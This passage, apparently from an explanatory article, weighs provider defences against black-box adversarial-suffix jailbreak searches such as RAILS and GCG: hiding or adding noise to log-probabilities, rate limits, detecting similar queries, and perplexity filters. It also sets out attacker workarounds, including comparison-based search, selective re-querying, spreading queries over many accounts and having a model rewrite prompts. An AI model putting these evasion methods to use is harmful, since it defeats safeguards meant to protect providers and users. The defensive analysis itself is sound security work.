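### Can a provider limit the feedback?

Hiding log-probabilities is the simplest defense, and it stops any search that depends on them. Earlier measurements suggest that attackers then need about ten times as many queries, although on some models a search based on comparisons has done almost as well as one with real probabilities. Hiding log-probabilities also deprives honest customers of useful information. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who relied on them to measure the model's confidence asks what to use instead.

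A provider could instead return the probabilities with random noise added. Suppose the noise in each loss has a standard deviation of σ, and the attacker wants to recognise a swap that lowers the loss by Δ. If they query both suffixes n times and average the results, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To make the improvement at least twice as large as this, they need

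$$n\ge\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

queries per suffix. In the turnip example, replacing "table" with "garden" lowered the loss by 0.71. With the natural noise of 0.068 that Hayase and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, one query per suffix is enough. With σ = 1, it takes 16.

An attacker can make fewer queries by repeating only those that look promising. For an honest customer, noise with σ = 1 would typically make a reported probability wrong by a factor of almost three. Noise strong enough to slow an attacker down therefore removes most of the reason for returning probabilities. The training losses that Labunets and colleagues used were noisy too, and their attack still worked. In neither case had a provider added the noise as a defence, and noise designed for that purpose might work better. For example, a provider could always add the same error to the same prompt, so that repeating a query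 wouldn't help.

Rate limits are much more effective against long searches than short ones. At one query per second, the 177,152 queries would take about two days, and 300 queries would take five minutes. A provider would have to allow fewer than 500 queries a day to make the long search take a year. That limit would be too low for many businesses and would still allow the short attack. OpenAI ties its limits to how much a customer has spent, so a new account can't immediately send as many queries as an established one. An attacker can open more accounts, but each one adds to the cost.

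A provider can also limit only the requests that reveal the most, such as those that return log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Google's interface reports reaching the daily limit for these requests after three calls. At that rate, the RAILS search would take about 160 years. Such a limit doesn't affect ordinary requests, though the user called the log-probability feature unusable.

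A provider can look for similar queries instead of counting them. RAILS sends 1,024 prompts per iteration that differ from the current one by a single random swap, a pattern that is easy to recognise if they all come from one account. But legitimate developers also often send thousands of prompts with the same long instructions and a different question at the end, and OpenAI gives discounts for repeated text. A detector would have to pick out small changes in a meaningless suffix. An attacker could also spread the search over many accounts or use a language model to rewrite the whole prompt each time. None of the studies above tests such a detector against a prompt search, so its value is uncertain.

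The gibberish itself is easier to detect. Hayase and colleagues expect that a filter for high-perplexity text would catch their attack. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* tested such a filter on Llama 2. The filter stopped more than half of the RAILS and GCG attacks that had worked without it, but RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests, compared with 14% for GCG and none for BEAST, which had also failed without the filter. At the threshold tested, the filter also blocked 5% of real users' prompts, which few companies would accept.
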